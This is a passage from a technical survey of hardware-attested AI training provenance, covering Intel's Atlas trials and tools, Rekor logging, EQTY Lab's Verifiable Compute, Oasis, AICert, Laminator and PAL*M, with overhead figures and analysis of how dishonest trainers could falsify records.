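### The BERT and BGE trials

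The Intel researchers tried the prototype on two fine-tuning pipelines. One adapted BERT, a text model, and covered everything from the pre-trained model to deployment. The other adapted BGE reranker, which sorts search results by how well they answer a query. This second pipeline ran on Intel Xeon processors and used two base models, Gemma-2B and MiniCPM-2B. Each training example contained a query, a relevant text and an irrelevant one.

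Training overhead stayed under 8% in every test, and the researchers attribute most of the overhead in the BERT trial to generating manifests. Verification time grew in proportion to model size. Caching and parallel checks cut verification time by up to 50% compared with a version that had neither. With caching, for example, the verifier can reuse its earlier result for the model if only the training data has changed since the last check.

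The researchers called these tests preliminary and planned more extensive ones. They did not report running times in seconds, dataset sizes, the number of repetitions, a separate overhead figure for the BGE trial, or how long the log takes to accept an entry. They also did not separate the overhead of running inside TDX from that of Atlas itself, or test whether a verifier would catch a provider who cheated.

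The 8% overhead is hard to apply to larger jobs without running times. If Atlas adds a fixed 48 seconds to write a manifest, that is 8% of a ten-minute job but only 0.13% of a ten-hour one. The overhead may not be fixed, though, because the sidecar also tracks checkpoints, the copies of the weights that a trainer saves during a run. Hashing is probably not the main source of overhead, since a model with two billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would take about three seconds to hash at the speed Guo and colleagues measured. The "up to 50%" figure for verification is also hard to interpret without running times.

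### What happens before the signature

Atlas collects information throughout an operation but signs it only at the end, so the steps in between have no signed records of their own, as in VerifiableFL. The log also does not reveal abandoned runs, because the client submits nothing until an operation ends. More frequent attestation would help, but the Atlas paper says that continuous hardware attestation of every component would add significant overhead. It suggests full checks at critical stages and lighter ones in between, but does not give the overhead of either.

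Guo and colleagues' objection to keeping secrets in a TEE applies to Atlas's signing key. Atlas's threat model excludes physical and side-channel attacks, even though the provider owns the machine. The exclusion matters less if the company rents the machine from a cloud operator with no interest in the result and hires someone else to do the training.

The design also treats the log as trusted, so customers would still need witnesses to check the log's operator. In the prototype, the verification service runs inside the sidecar, next to the pipeline it checks. The researchers did this for convenience. A customer could run a separate verifier, but they did not test that arrangement.

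Atlas protects data moving between the CPU and the GPU, but leaves fuller attestation of the GPU's own work to future confidential hardware. Guo and colleagues have since used NVIDIA H100s in confidential mode, so this gap looks easier to close than it did. Training across several machines is harder to attest, because each TEE would have to attest to the others and the record would have to cover the gradients and weights that pass between them. Atlas leaves this to future work too, which rules out the prototype for almost all large models.

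### The released tools

Intel Labs has released parts of Atlas as open-source software. The main tool, Atlas CLI, is a command-line program. Its package listing, Intel Labs' *Atlas CLI* (2025), dates the first release to June 2025 and version 0.2.0 to October. The tool requires much more of the operator than the prototype did. In the workflow that Spoczynski and colleagues describe, the operator runs it after fine-tuning. Using the commands in *Atlas CLI Examples*, the operator creates separate manifests for the raw data, the processed data and the model, then links them by entering their identifiers.

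The trainer who used a book, represented by the number 3, without permission could easily abuse this by making a manifest for a dataset containing 4, 5 and 2, making another for the weight 1, and linking the two. Every hash and signature would be correct, although training on 4, 5 and 2 would give the weight 2. An auditor would have to repeat the training to discover the mismatch. The prototype's client was supposed to prevent this by hashing the data that went into the pipeline.

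Running the tool on TDX hardware is optional and does not solve the problem. The tool can add a hardware report to the manifest, and Spoczynski and colleagues write that signatures and measurements can then be traced to a specific virtual machine and platform. But in the source code of a later version, *atlas-cli 0.3.0*, the function that requests the report does not include a hash of the model, the data or the signing key in the request. Nothing in the report therefore appears to tie it to the manifest, so an operator could copy a genuine report from one manifest into another. If the operator requests a report on a machine without TDX, the tool supplies a mock one, which is useful for testing but means that a verifier has to check the report itself, not just that one exists.

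The word "attestation" can also mislead users of these tools. *TDX Workload Attestation*, by the developers of the library that obtains the TDX report, uses the word for any authenticated claim about a component and distinguishes this from remote attestation, the hardware proof that a verifier elsewhere can check.

Intel Labs' *Atlas CLI User Guide* makes users responsible for creating and protecting their own signing keys, whereas the original design generated the key inside the TEE. Code labelled version 0.2.0 also signs a manifest before adding links to earlier manifests. In the tool's ordinary format, the signature cannot cover those links, so someone could change them without invalidating the signature. The original design signed the links as part of the attestation.

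These are faults in early software and do not count against the design. The readme for version 0.3.0 of Intel Labs' *Atlas CLI* still describes the code as unstable and not intended for production. But anyone who wants the guarantees of the 2025 design would have to add several important parts to the software.

### Rekor as a store for lineage

Spoczynski and colleagues listed Rekor among the storage options when they announced the tool, but in *atlas-cli 0.2.0* the storage function only printed a message and returned a dummy identifier. Version 0.3.0 submits manifests, by default to Sigstore's public log.

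Ordinary Rekor lacks the checks that Intel added to the prototype's version, so a log entry is not evidence that the TDX report is genuine. Each entry contains the manifest's hash, the signature and the signer's certificate. The user keeps the manifest itself, which suits a company that wants to keep its dataset names private. But a buyer cannot trace the model's history from the log alone, because the links are in files that the company holds. If the company deletes those files, the log still shows that it signed something, but a buyer can no longer find out what it signed.

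The missing files also affect the tool, which usually links manifests by fetching the earlier one from storage and hashing it. *atlas-cli 0.3.0* returns an error when asked to fetch a manifest from Rekor, so an operator apparently has to keep linked manifests somewhere else.

The tool's verification command fetches the log entry, compares the hash of the user's manifest with the logged hash, and checks the signature against the certificate in the same entry. It does not check an inclusion proof or a signed root, so a dishonest server could return a plausible entry that is not in the log. A buyer who wants to rule this out needs another tool.

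Intel Labs may soon have to revise the connection, which uses an entry type that NVIDIA calls legacy in its documentation for Rekor v2. The connection also reads the logging time from the entry, but Sigstore's developers have removed timestamps from the new log.

Intel Labs has also built its own log, the *Atlas Transparency Log Service* (2025). It stores complete manifests of up to 10 MB and provides inclusion and consistency proofs, so a verifier could follow the links without asking the trainer for files. But a trainer can run the service itself, and would then control both the database and the signing key, which is kept in an ordinary file by default. The service has no command for deleting a manifest, but its operator could rebuild the database without a given manifest and sign the new root. The listed features do not include independent witnesses to catch this. Intel Labs does not recommend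 this software for production either.

### Model signing and the supply-chain standards

Atlas borrows much of its structure from work on ordinary software, whose buyers also want to know who built it and from what. in-toto provides a format for signed statements about how a file was made. SLSA, a Linux Foundation framework, sets graded requirements for protecting software builds and recording where the results came from. SCITT, an architecture from the internet-standards community, describes how a producer can register signed statements with a transparency service and receive proof of registration. The source listing in Docs.rs' *atlas-cli 0.3.0* includes modules for in-toto and SLSA. Atlas adds hardware evidence about the machine that did the work.

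The tool also supports OpenSSF Model Signing, a specification from the Open Source Security Foundation for signing a model's files together. Spoczynski and colleagues had listed this as a future addition. In this format, the tool calculates one hash for the model, puts the C2PA manifest in an in-toto statement about that hash, and signs the whole statement. The signature therefore covers links added when the operator creates the manifest, which avoids the weakness in the ordinary format. The operator still supplies the key and chooses what to link.

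No organisation is publicly known to use Atlas for models it sells or deploys. Plain model signing has spread further, probably because a publisher can add it after training without changing the hardware or the pipeline. Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available* lists model signing in NGC, NVIDIA's software catalogue, among the adoptions of Sigstore-signed attestations and dates it to July 2025. Red Hat's *Release Notes* for version 1.3 of its Trusted Artifact Signer include signing and verifying AI models as a Technology Preview. Sigstore has also introduced a tool for validating models on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. A customer can use such a signature to confirm that a model is the one its publisher signed, but must still trust the publisher's account of the training data.

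## Verifiable Compute, Oasis and AICert: training certificates offered by companies

Three companies have gone beyond model signing by producing certificates that link a model to its training data and code. EQTY Lab markets one to businesses and governments, Oasis Labs built one as a demonstration, and Mithril Security released one as open-source software. Each company or a partner has described putting the results on a public ledger. None is known to have signed a record for every training step. Most published accounts come from the companies or their partners, and few include measurements.

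### EQTY Lab's notary

EQTY Lab announced Verifiable Compute in December 2024. EQTY Lab (2024) described a "notary" that isolates sensitive AI operations and keeps a tamperproof record of the data and code used to train or run a model. It runs inside TEEs, using Intel's TDX on the CPU and extending the protection to NVIDIA's H100 and H200 GPUs.

In the fine-tuning job from the Atlas example, the notary would presumably hash the base weight 10, the clean data 4, 3 and 2, the training code and the final weight 1, and sign the hashes. EQTY Lab calls the result a lineage certificate and says that anyone can verify it in a browser, even years later. The company offered a white paper with the announcement, but the announcement itself did not explain how the notary protects its signing key.

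EQTY Lab also described a gate that halts an AI system if it fails a mandatory check. Such a gate could stop a job before it trains on a book the trainer has no right to use, whereas VerifiableFL leaves evidence for a later audit. The company training the model will often write the gate's rules, so an outsider who relies on the gate has to check which rules it enforced as well as whether the chip was genuine.

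Accounts differ on how much Intel and NVIDIA contributed. The security company NSFOCUS describes Verifiable Compute as a joint development by EQTY Lab, Intel and NVIDIA. In *Verifiable Compute*, Intel vice-president Anand Pashupathy (posting as AnandP) credits EQTY Lab with developing the framework on top of Intel's technology. His account seems more accurate, because the notary runs on TEEs that Intel and NVIDIA already offered to everyone. He adds that customers can connect the framework to Intel's attestation service, which gives them a check that does not depend on EQTY Lab.

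### What reaches the Hedera ledger

Hedera is a public blockchain governed by a council of large companies. According to Hedera (2024), EQTY Lab's software compiles attestations from the TEEs into a manifest and anchors it on the blockchain. The manifest can describe an entire AI pipeline. Anchoring usually means storing only a hash. If EQTY Lab stores only a hash, a customer still needs the manifest to trace a model's history.

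Hedera also wrote that its network logs each AI computation, which sounds much more detailed. Both statements can be true if a "computation" is a whole training job. EQTY Lab's *API Reference* describes software that captures lineage and outputs when it runs Python code that a developer has labeled @compute. The level of detail therefore seems to depend on the developer, who would get one record by labeling the code for a whole job and might get one per step by labeling the code for a single training step. Neither company has announced a training run recorded step by step.

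The blockchain's timestamp helps prevent backdating, a problem that VerifiableFL left open. Suppose researchers publish an attack on TDX in June. Anyone who learns of it could use it to produce false records and claim that they date from March, but could not add an entry to Hedera with a March timestamp. This is a good argument, which Hedera makes itself, but it does not cover an attacker who found the flaw privately in February. An early timestamp therefore makes a record more credible but does not prove that it is genuine.

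The ledger appears to be optional. EQTY Lab did not mention Hedera in its December announcement, and Pashupathy does not name a ledger. The notary's signatures would work without one, but a customer would then have no public evidence of when the notary made them.

### The MindEye2 demonstration

The most specific public example involves MindEye2, a model that reconstructs images from brain scans. In *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*, a talk for EQTY Lab, Morrison (2025) showed the model's history in Lineage Explorer, a tool that uses a manifest to draw a graph of the training, tuning, benchmark tests and inference. An auditor can follow the graph without seeing the model or the data, and Morrison said that EQTY Lab had verified the benchmark results without rerunning the pipeline.

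The graph also showed that the computations ran on Intel and NVIDIA chips in North Carolina. A chip's attestation can establish its type but does not normally include its location, so the location probably came from the operator or the cloud provider. An auditor needs to know which entries in such a graph are supported by the hardware and which were entered by a person.

Morrison put the overhead of Verifiable Compute at "only 10% of the compute asset". She probably meant that the job used about 10% more computing, although she could have been referring to the price of the hardware. She did not say how EQTY Lab measured the figure, and she told the audience that the subject was outside her expertise. The figure is plausible, since Atlas added under 8% and VerifiableFL added between 5% and 11%.

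Intel's 2025 Atlas paper states that Lineage Explorer lacked cryptographic guarantees, even though another part of Intel was promoting Verifiable Compute. The disagreement probably comes from looking at different versions. The paper's remark seems to concern Lineage Explorer as a tool for tracking lineage, without the hardware notary. Morrison used it to display records from Verifiable Compute, where any guarantee comes from the signatures on the manifest, not from the tool that draws the graph.

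EQTY Lab's newer open-source library for signing and storing data, *integrity* (2026), offers nine ways to sign. One uses the Verifiable Compute notary, but the three enabled by default use keys held in ordinary software. A signature made with one of those keys is not evidence that a trusted chip did the work.

### The 400,000-fold claim

In July 2025, EQTY Lab announced a version for Blackwell, the NVIDIA GPU generation after the H100 and H200. EQTY Lab (2025) claimed performance gains of "over 400,000x" compared with "conventional methods", but did not name the methods, task or hardware used for the comparison. Four months later, Hedera's *Bringing trust to AI on next generation hardware from NVIDIA and Intel* (2025) repeated the figure but changed the baseline to "conventional cryptographic methods". Neither source reported a test. The December 2024 white paper predates the Blackwell work.

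"Conventional cryptographic methods" most likely means zero-knowledge proofs. If Verifiable Compute takes 1.1 times as long as ordinary computing, as Morrison's 10% suggests, then a method 400,000 times slower takes 440,000 times as long as ordinary computing, so a one-second computation would take about five days.

Published overheads for such proofs are mostly far lower. For training logistic regression, Chantasantitam and colleagues cite a range of up to 4,200 times the ordinary time, which would make Verifiable Compute about 3,800 times faster. Large language models are a closer comparison. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which proves which model produced a given reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives FlashProve's overhead as about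 72 times per GPU on a model with 400 billion parameters, which would make Verifiable Compute about 65 times faster.

FlashProve came out sixteen months after EQTY Lab's claim and does not cover training, so it cannot show that the claim was false at the time. A slow proof system applied to a large model might have justified the claim. But even a correct figure would be of little use for judging how much Verifiable Compute slows a job, because signing a hash is always vastly faster than generating a zero-knowledge proof. A customer deciding whether to adopt the product needs to know how much slower the job runs than it would without protection, and the only public figure for this slowdown is 10%.

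### From training to agents

It is unclear when customers could first use Verifiable Compute. In December 2024, EQTY Lab said it had delivered the product that month to its first clients, in the life sciences, the public sector, finance and media, but did not name them. On the same day, Hedera wrote that the product would launch in early 2025. In November 2025, Hedera wrote both that EQTY Lab had launched the product and that it would launch in 2026. The dates may refer to different versions or levels of availability, but the companies have not explained the difference.

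EQTY Lab named two partners in the Blackwell announcement. SCAN, a British cloud provider, supplied the GPUs for development, and its chief executive said SCAN was the first infrastructure provider to deploy Verifiable Compute on Blackwell. Accenture, a consulting firm, "will be testing and deploying" the product in software for the public sector and defence, with records registered on Hedera. Its plans concern AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Neither company said it had trained a model with Verifiable Compute.

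EQTY Lab's more recent work also concerns agents. EQTY Lab (2026) announced Verifiable Runtime, which monitors agents from a separate NVIDIA processor that the agents cannot reach. That processor hashes the code and the state of its execution and signs the result with its own keys. EQTY Lab says this adds almost no load to the machine running the agent. The announcement does not mention training or Hedera. Commercial demand may be greater for this product than for training certificates, since businesses that use agents want to know what those agents are doing, while few customers currently insist on evidence of how a supplier trained its model.

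### Fine-tuning on Oasis

Oasis Labs has made smaller claims and described its work in more detail. In *Verifiable AI*, the company fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, an open language model from Meta, to teach it a fact from after its original training. It used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the model's existing weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional numbers called an adapter. In the single-weight example, the original weight would stay at 10 and the adapter would be −9.

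The job ran in a confidential virtual machine on a server with an NVIDIA H100 and an AMD processor. When the virtual machine starts, the AMD processor measures the virtual machine's firmware, kernel and start-up settings. Those settings include the hashes of two disk images, one containing the operating system and the other containing the job's configuration. A start-up script checks the images against these hashes. Further scripts verify the GPU, receive the training code, check the code against an expected hash and run it. The measurement therefore covers the training code indirectly, provided the expected hash is part of the measured configuration.

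The training code first creates a key pair and requests an attestation report containing the fingerprint of the public key. Then it trains the adapter. When training ends, it writes a manifest with information about the adapter, the base model and the training data, and signs the manifest with the private key. A verifier can follow the signatures from the chip maker to the model:

```
AMD root key --> chip's key --> attestation report

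|

v
                 manifest <-- virtual machine's key
```

The chip signs its report before training begins, so its signature doesn't cover the hash of the finished adapter. The virtual machine signs that hash instead, using a key held in its memory. Guo and colleagues warned against this arrangement because anyone who extracts the key can sign a manifest for an adapter trained elsewhere. Oasis Labs could reduce the risk by requesting a second report containing the manifest's hash once training ends. AMD's SEV-SNP already allows this. The hardware's signature would then cover the result, although attackers could still target the keys that the virtual machine uses to request reports.

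A separate program watches a repository for new models. It runs under Runtime Offchain Logic (ROFL), the Oasis framework for running software outside a blockchain and sending the results to it. When a new model appears, the program traces the chip's key to AMD's root key, checks the signature and selected fields in the attestation report, and confirms that the key in the report matches the one that signed the manifest. If all the checks pass, it publishes the hashes of the model and manifest to a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain.

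An entry on the Oasis blockchain is therefore stronger evidence than one in the public Rekor log, which accepts Atlas manifests without checking their hardware reports. A buyer can look up the manifest's hash on Oasis and see that the manifest passed a fixed set of tests. But the listed tests do not include the GPU's own attestation, which only the start-up script inside the virtual machine checks, so the buyer has to rely on that script.

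The manifest is also not on the blockchain, so a buyer needs a copy from the repository to find out which data the trainer used. The program can read only what people put in the repository, so there is no public record of abandoned runs.

Fine-tuning took an average of 30 seconds over five trials, compared with 12 seconds on the same machine without protection. Oasis Labs warned that this 2.4-fold slowdown on a "toy example" might not apply to jobs of other sizes. Longer jobs probably slow down by a smaller proportion, since Guo and colleagues measured slowdowns of 1% to 7% from confidential virtual machines in such jobs. Most of the extra 18 seconds was therefore probably a fixed delay, perhaps from copying the model to the GPU over an encrypted connection. An extra 18 seconds would lengthen a one-hour job by 0.5%.

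Oasis Labs called the work a proof of concept and did not name any users. It hopes the method will support marketplaces where customers choose models by their recorded origins and data contributors are paid. The demonstration combined hardware attestation with a blockchain, but made one record for the whole training job.

### AICert's use of a TPM

The start-up Mithril Security developed AICert with support from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks. AICert produces one certificate per fine-tuning job. Millet describes the certificate in *AICert v1.0* as a model card, signed by a virtual TPM, that ties the weights to the training data and process.

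A TPM has numbered registers for hashes. Software cannot write an arbitrary value into one of these registers. It can only extend the register, which means that the TPM combines the existing value with a new one and hashes the pair:

new value = H(old value, added hash).

Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview* explains which registers the system uses. For the single-weight model, the important entries would be as follows:

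| When | Register | What goes into it |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 0 to 4 | hashes of the firmware and operating system |
| Before training | 15 | hash of the server's certificate |
| Before training | 14 | hashes of the configuration, base weight 10 and data 4, 3, 2 |
| After training | 8 | hash of the final weight 1 |

AICert then requests a quote, which is a signed copy of all the registers. A customer checks the signature and compares the start-up values with those of the published AICert software. If the trainer provides the data, the customer also checks it against its hash.

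Suppose that after training, the trainer wants to change the 3 in the record to a 5. Adding H(4, 5, 2) to register 14 does not remove the earlier hash, and the combined value will match neither dataset on its own. Restarting the machine clears the register, but the trainer would have to rerun the job under the approved software. With the same optimizer, batches of 4, 5 and 2 take the weight from 10 to 7, then 4.5 and finally 2, which does not match the published weight of 1.

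AICert also limits what the training program can load. The trainer has to specify exact versions of the base model and dataset, and the software downloads them before training starts. After that, the training container has no outside connection, so it cannot fetch an unrecorded dataset during training. The firewall rules are part of the measured operating system, so changing them changes the value in register 4.

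The signature is weaker evidence than it first appears because users have to trust the cloud provider, as Mithril Security states. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes TPMs as specialised hardware found in most servers, but AICert runs on Azure and uses a virtual TPM supplied by Microsoft. The VerifiableFL prototype also relied on a virtual TPM, but ran it inside a confidential virtual machine whose security processor attested the TPM's key. An AICert customer relies on Microsoft to vouch for what the trainer did. That may be enough when Microsoft has no interest in the result, but it would not help if a company that owned its data centres wanted to certify its own training.

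Aguirre and Millet sometimes claim more than the system can do. They write that a verifier can confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors, but later in the same article they say that the project does not yet address how to detect poisoned models or datasets. Mithril Security's documentation supports the more cautious statement, since it leaves users to inspect the code and data themselves. Even a full inspection would not cover the base model's original training.

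The project had other limits in 2024. It accepted only data publicly available online, which excludes most companies' own datasets, and it did not support training from scratch. No third party had audited it, and nobody had tested how well it resisted attack. Support for confidential GPUs was planned next. Mithril Security claims in the readme for *AICert* (2023) that the system does not slow training, but gives no measurements. The claim is believable for the training itself, because AICert computes its hashes before and after training and does not encrypt the GPU's work, but preparing the machine and hashing the files must take some time.

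The same readme warns against using the software in production. The most recent change to the code was in June 2024, a month before the Future of Life Institute announced the project, according to an index that last checked the code in May 2025. Mithril Security has not named any organisation that uses AICert for its models.

According to Mithril Security's product page, *AICert*, a trainer can store the certificate on a public ledger, but the documented workflow has no step for doing so. The software returns the certificate to the trainer's computer as a file called attestation.json. Mithril Security recommends a separate folder for each job because the next job run from the same folder overwrites the file.

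## Laminator and PAL*M: attested statements about a model and its data

AICert's certificate describes a whole fine-tuning job, and customers have to draw their own conclusions from it. They often want to know something narrower, such as whether a model was trained on a particular dataset or how it scored on a particular test. In property attestation, a program inside the TEE computes the answer to one such question, and the hardware signs the answer along with hashes of the relevant model and data.

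Property attestation comes from computer security, where it shows that a machine has some property, whatever its exact configuration. Duddu, Das and colleagues applied it to training data in *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (2023). Draft regulations would have required trainers to show, for example, that a dataset reflected the diversity of the population. The paper's cryptographic method required retraining the model for each verification. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues replaced the cryptography with a TEE in *LAMINATOR* (2024).

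### Four enclaves and one model card

Google, Hugging Face and other companies publish model cards, short documents that list a model's intended use, training data and test results. The company that made the model usually writes the card, so readers have to trust it. Hugging Face can measure and sign some results itself, but the model's owner must give it the model. Laminator instead generates the card's entries inside a TEE on the owner's machine.

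It uses Intel's SGX, an older TEE that protects a single program, and divides the work among four enclaves:

| Enclave | What it computes | What the hardware signs |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | the share of records with some attribute, such as sex | the share, H(training data) |
| Training | the model | H(model), H(architecture), H(training data), H(settings) |
| Metric | accuracy, fairness or robustness | the result, H(model), H(test data) |
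| Inference | one output | H(model), H(input), H(output) |

Each enclave runs a Python script called a measurer, and the enclave's measurement covers the script and the libraries it loads. The script writes its result as a fragment of a model card, and the hardware signs the fragment's hash.

A verifier receives the fragments in a bundle and checks their signatures. It then looks up each enclave's measurement in a list that shows which claims the enclave may make, so a metric enclave can state an accuracy but not a training set. It merges the fragments with the same model hash into one card. *Machine Learning Property Attestations using TEEs*, a conference poster by Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), gives an example in which a customer can conclude from such a bundle that an output came from model M, which was trained on dataset D with distribution F and has accuracy p on test T.

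The hardware cannot verify that a file called T is the well-known test of that name, so the verifier needs a certificate from the publisher that gives the test's hash. Somebody also has to decide which enclaves to include in the list of permitted claims. In the prototype, this list is hard-coded in the verifier.

### Laminator's overhead

Duddu and colleagues tested small models on census records, photographs of faces and film reviews. The table shows how long the work itself took and how much time hashing and signing added.

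| Attestation | Data | Time for the work | Extra time | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution of sex and race | census | 10 s | 0.04 s | 0.4% |
| Distribution of sex and race | faces | 54 s | 1.1 s | 2% |
| Training | census, small model | 11 s | 0.04 s | 0.3% |
| Training | reviews, larger model | 59 hours | 0.12 s | under 0.01% |
| Accuracy | census, small model | 10 s | 0.03 s | 0.35% |
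| One output | faces, small model | 229 ms | 91 ms | 40% |
| One output | census, small model | 0.75 ms | 30 ms | 3,955% |

Signing took 15 to 32 milliseconds regardless of the job, so it added noticeable overhead only to very short jobs. The researchers suggest attesting many outputs together. Alternatively, the enclave can create its own key, have the hardware attest that key once, and sign each output with it. This cut the overhead for single outputs to between 17% and 117%. However, the key would then sit in the enclave's memory, which Guo and colleagues designed exclaves to avoid.

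These percentages exclude the overhead of SGX itself, because the researchers compared each job with the same job in an enclave without hashing or signing. That overhead can be large. In the poster's measurements, an enclave took 36 seconds to start before a 3.5-second accuracy test, while signing took 6 milliseconds.

The film-review model had only two million parameters, yet training it on a CPU took 59 hours. Nobody could train a language model of useful size this way, so the group needed GPUs.

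### Joining the CPU and the GPU

In January 2026, several of the same researchers posted PAL*M, which applies property attestation to large generative models. Their prototype runs in a confidential virtual machine on Intel TDX with 128 GB of memory and one NVIDIA H100.

When the virtual machine starts, it establishes session keys with the GPU, which tie their later communication to that particular GPU. It also obtains an attestation token describing the GPU's driver, firmware and settings. After an operation such as fine-tuning, the virtual machine combines the token with hashes of the inputs and outputs and requests one TDX quote covering them all. The token would be missing if the machine's operator had supplied a GPU without confidential mode. The evidence about what the GPU computed still comes from the program on the CPU, which sent the GPU its work and hashed the results.

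The researchers checked the protocol with Tamarin, a tool for proving that security protocols meet their goals. In their Tamarin model, an attacker who controlled the host and the network could not get a false statement accepted. However, they modeled the virtual machine and GPU as a single trusted unit, so the analysis did not cover whether an attacker could switch GPUs during a job. They also excluded physical attacks, including swapping the GPU hardware.

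### Measuring a dataset that stays on disk

Laminator reads its input files into protected memory and hashes them there. A language model's training text can be too large for this. The Pile, a public dataset, takes up more than 800 GB. Training software usually leaves such a dataset on disk and fetches records in random order as it needs them. The machine's operator controls the disk and could alter a record after the program hashes the dataset but before training reads it. The researchers criticise Atlas for hashing whole files, which leaves this gap.

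PAL*M hashes each record at the moment the program reads it. An ordinary chain of hashes would give a different result for every random order, so the system uses a multiset hash, which multiplies the records' hashes together. Multiplication gives the same product in any order. For the dataset 4, 3, 2, the calculation is

MSH(D) = h(4, 1) × h(3, 2) × h(2, 3) mod q,

where h hashes a record together with its position in the dataset. Suppose the three hashes are 5, 7 and 6, and q is 23. The product is 210, which leaves a remainder of 3 on division by 23. If the operator replaces the 3 with a 5 and the new record hashes to 9, the product is 270 and the remainder 17, so the change shows. The prototype uses a prime of 2,048 bits for q, which makes it impractical to find a different dataset with the same result.

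Including the position prevents a subtler attack, in which the operator returns the third record when the program asks for the first. This would let the operator control the order of training, which can affect a model's fairness. With the position included, the record would enter the product as h(2, 1) instead of h(2, 3), and the result would change.

Multiset hashing requires the program to read every record exactly once. VerifiableFL's Merkle tree has no such requirement and exposes an altered block as soon as the program reads it. With a multiset hash, the mismatch appears only when somebody compares the final product with the expected value, perhaps after hours of training. The product also does not record the order of the batches, so an auditor repeating the training would need to get the order elsewhere.

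A dataset's publisher is more likely to provide an ordinary hash than a multiset hash. The TEE can link the two by reading the dataset once, computing both hashes, and signing a hash of the pair. This "measurement binding" took 338 seconds for a hundredth of BookCorpus, a collection of text from unpublished novels. At that speed, the whole collection would take over nine hours, but the trainer has to do this only once for each dataset.

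### PAL*M's properties and their cost

The system defines eight kinds of statement. Three concern datasets: how a program processed the data, how an attribute is distributed in it, and the binding of its two hashes. Three cover training, later changes to the weights such as fine-tuning, and evaluation on a test. The last two link a reply or a whole chat session to the model that produced it.

The researchers trained GPT-2 on BookCorpus and fine-tuned three newer models on 52,000 instruction-answer pairs. The percentages below, calculated from their running times, are increases over the same job on the same confidential hardware without hashing or attestation.

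| Operation | Model | Dataset in memory | Dataset on disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute distribution | none | 0.02% | 74% |
| Preprocessing | none | 0.4% | 60% |
| Training | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 0.01% | 6% |
| Fine-tuning | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| Fine-tuning | Gemma 3, 4 billion | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| Fine-tuning | Phi-4-Mini, 3.8 billion | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| MMLU, a multiple-choice test | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 2.6% | 13% |
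| Translation test | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.4% | 0.5% |

Hashing a record from disk took about 2.4 milliseconds in every operation. This made little difference when fine-tuning Llama, which took 311 milliseconds per record, but mattered more when calculating an attribute's distribution, which took less than 4 milliseconds. Switching to a multiset hash based on elliptic curves cut the hashing time in the distribution test by 47%.

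With attestation, compressing Llama's weights to fewer bits took 5% longer, and a session of 50 prompts took 13% longer. A single reply took 43 seconds instead of 15, mostly because the program had to hash the whole model first. PAL*M reports this as a 66% overhead because its percentages are shares of the total time, including attestation. Its headline figure of under 11% for common operations is calculated the same way.

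The overhead for training and fine-tuning is low on either measure, but the experiments were small. Even the full BookCorpus took up only 5.5 GB of memory on a machine with 128 GB, so the researchers never tested the disk method on a dataset too large for memory. They also assume that the model fits in one GPU's memory. If training were spread across several machines, each could attest to its share of the data, and multiplying the multiset hashes would give the hash of the whole dataset. The researchers leave the harder problems, including how to handle a corrupted machine, to future work.

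### A buyer checks a fine-tuned model

Suppose a buyer wants proof that a model was fine-tuned on dataset D and reached score S. The base model has a weight of 10, D is 4, 3, 2, and the fine-tuned model has a weight of 1. The test T contains the numbers 2 and 3, and the score is the average distance between them and the weight, so S = 1.5 and a lower score is better. The buyer needs three attestations:

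| Attestation | What the hardware signs |
|---|---|
| Measurement binding | a hash of H(D) and MSH(D) together |
| Fine-tuning | H(10), MSH(D), H(settings), H(1) |
| Evaluation | H(1), H(T), H(1.5) |

After checking the signatures, the approved code and the GPU tokens, the buyer compares the hashes:

| Item | What must match |
|---|---|
| Dataset | the publisher's H(D) and the MSH(D) from fine-tuning, hashed together, must give the value in the binding attestation |
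| Base model | H(10) from fine-tuning and the hash from the base model's developer |
| Fine-tuned model | H(1) from fine-tuning, H(1) from evaluation, and the hash of the file the buyer received |
| Test | H(T) from evaluation and the hash from the test's publisher |
| Score | H(1.5) from evaluation and the hash of the score the seller claims |

A real language model also has a tokenizer, which turns text into numbers. The tokenizer's hash must be the same in fine-tuning and evaluation. If the seller processed D before using it, the buyer needs a fourth attestation that connects the original data to the processed version. A buyer who uses the model over the internet has no file to hash, and would need an attestation with each reply or session to know that the replies came from the same model.

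Suppose the seller also has a model with a weight of 2.5, tuned on the test, which scores 0.5. The seller cannot combine this score with the honest model's training record, because the evaluation contains H(2.5) and the fine-tuning attestation contains H(1). The seller could instead tune a model on the test first and present it as the base model for an honest run on D, but its hash would then differ from the one the base model's developer published. If the developer had trained the base model on the test, however, all the hashes would match, and the buyer could not detect this from the three attestations.

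### What the buyer gives up

The buyer checks three statements no matter how long the fine-tuning took, while VerifiableFL's auditor needs a signed record for each operation in every round. The seller also reveals less, since the buyer does not see the data, the settings or any intermediate model. Providing these statements seems a better fit than handing over a full lineage for a company that wants to answer a specific question from a customer or regulator.

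The saving comes from deciding in advance what to measure. Some properties of D can still be measured later, because its hash is already on record. If the buyer asks next year what share of D is medical text, the seller can run a new measurer on D, provided the seller still has the data and is willing. But there is signed evidence of whether the error suddenly rose halfway through fine-tuning only if the original program measured it.

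A property's name can also overstate what the code does. Duddu and colleagues point out that attesting to training with differential privacy confirms that the program ran, not that its privacy guarantee is correct. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) makes the same point about scoring, where a model that consistently follows flawed criteria produces attestable but poor evaluations. The buyer therefore has to read the measurer's code or trust whoever reviewed it.

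Even so, an attested card is much stronger evidence than one that the seller only signs. Under the signing approach in the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026), a customer who discovers a false claim can trust its author less afterwards, but nobody is likely to discover a false claim about private training data.

EVOLVE's monitor is designed to record attempts to exploit bugs in the measured program, but it cannot yet protect training on a GPU, so these bugs remain a problem. Chantasantitam and colleagues explain that NVIDIA's drivers need a full operating-system kernel, which EVOLVE does not support, and that the monitor cannot see what the GPU writes to its own memory.

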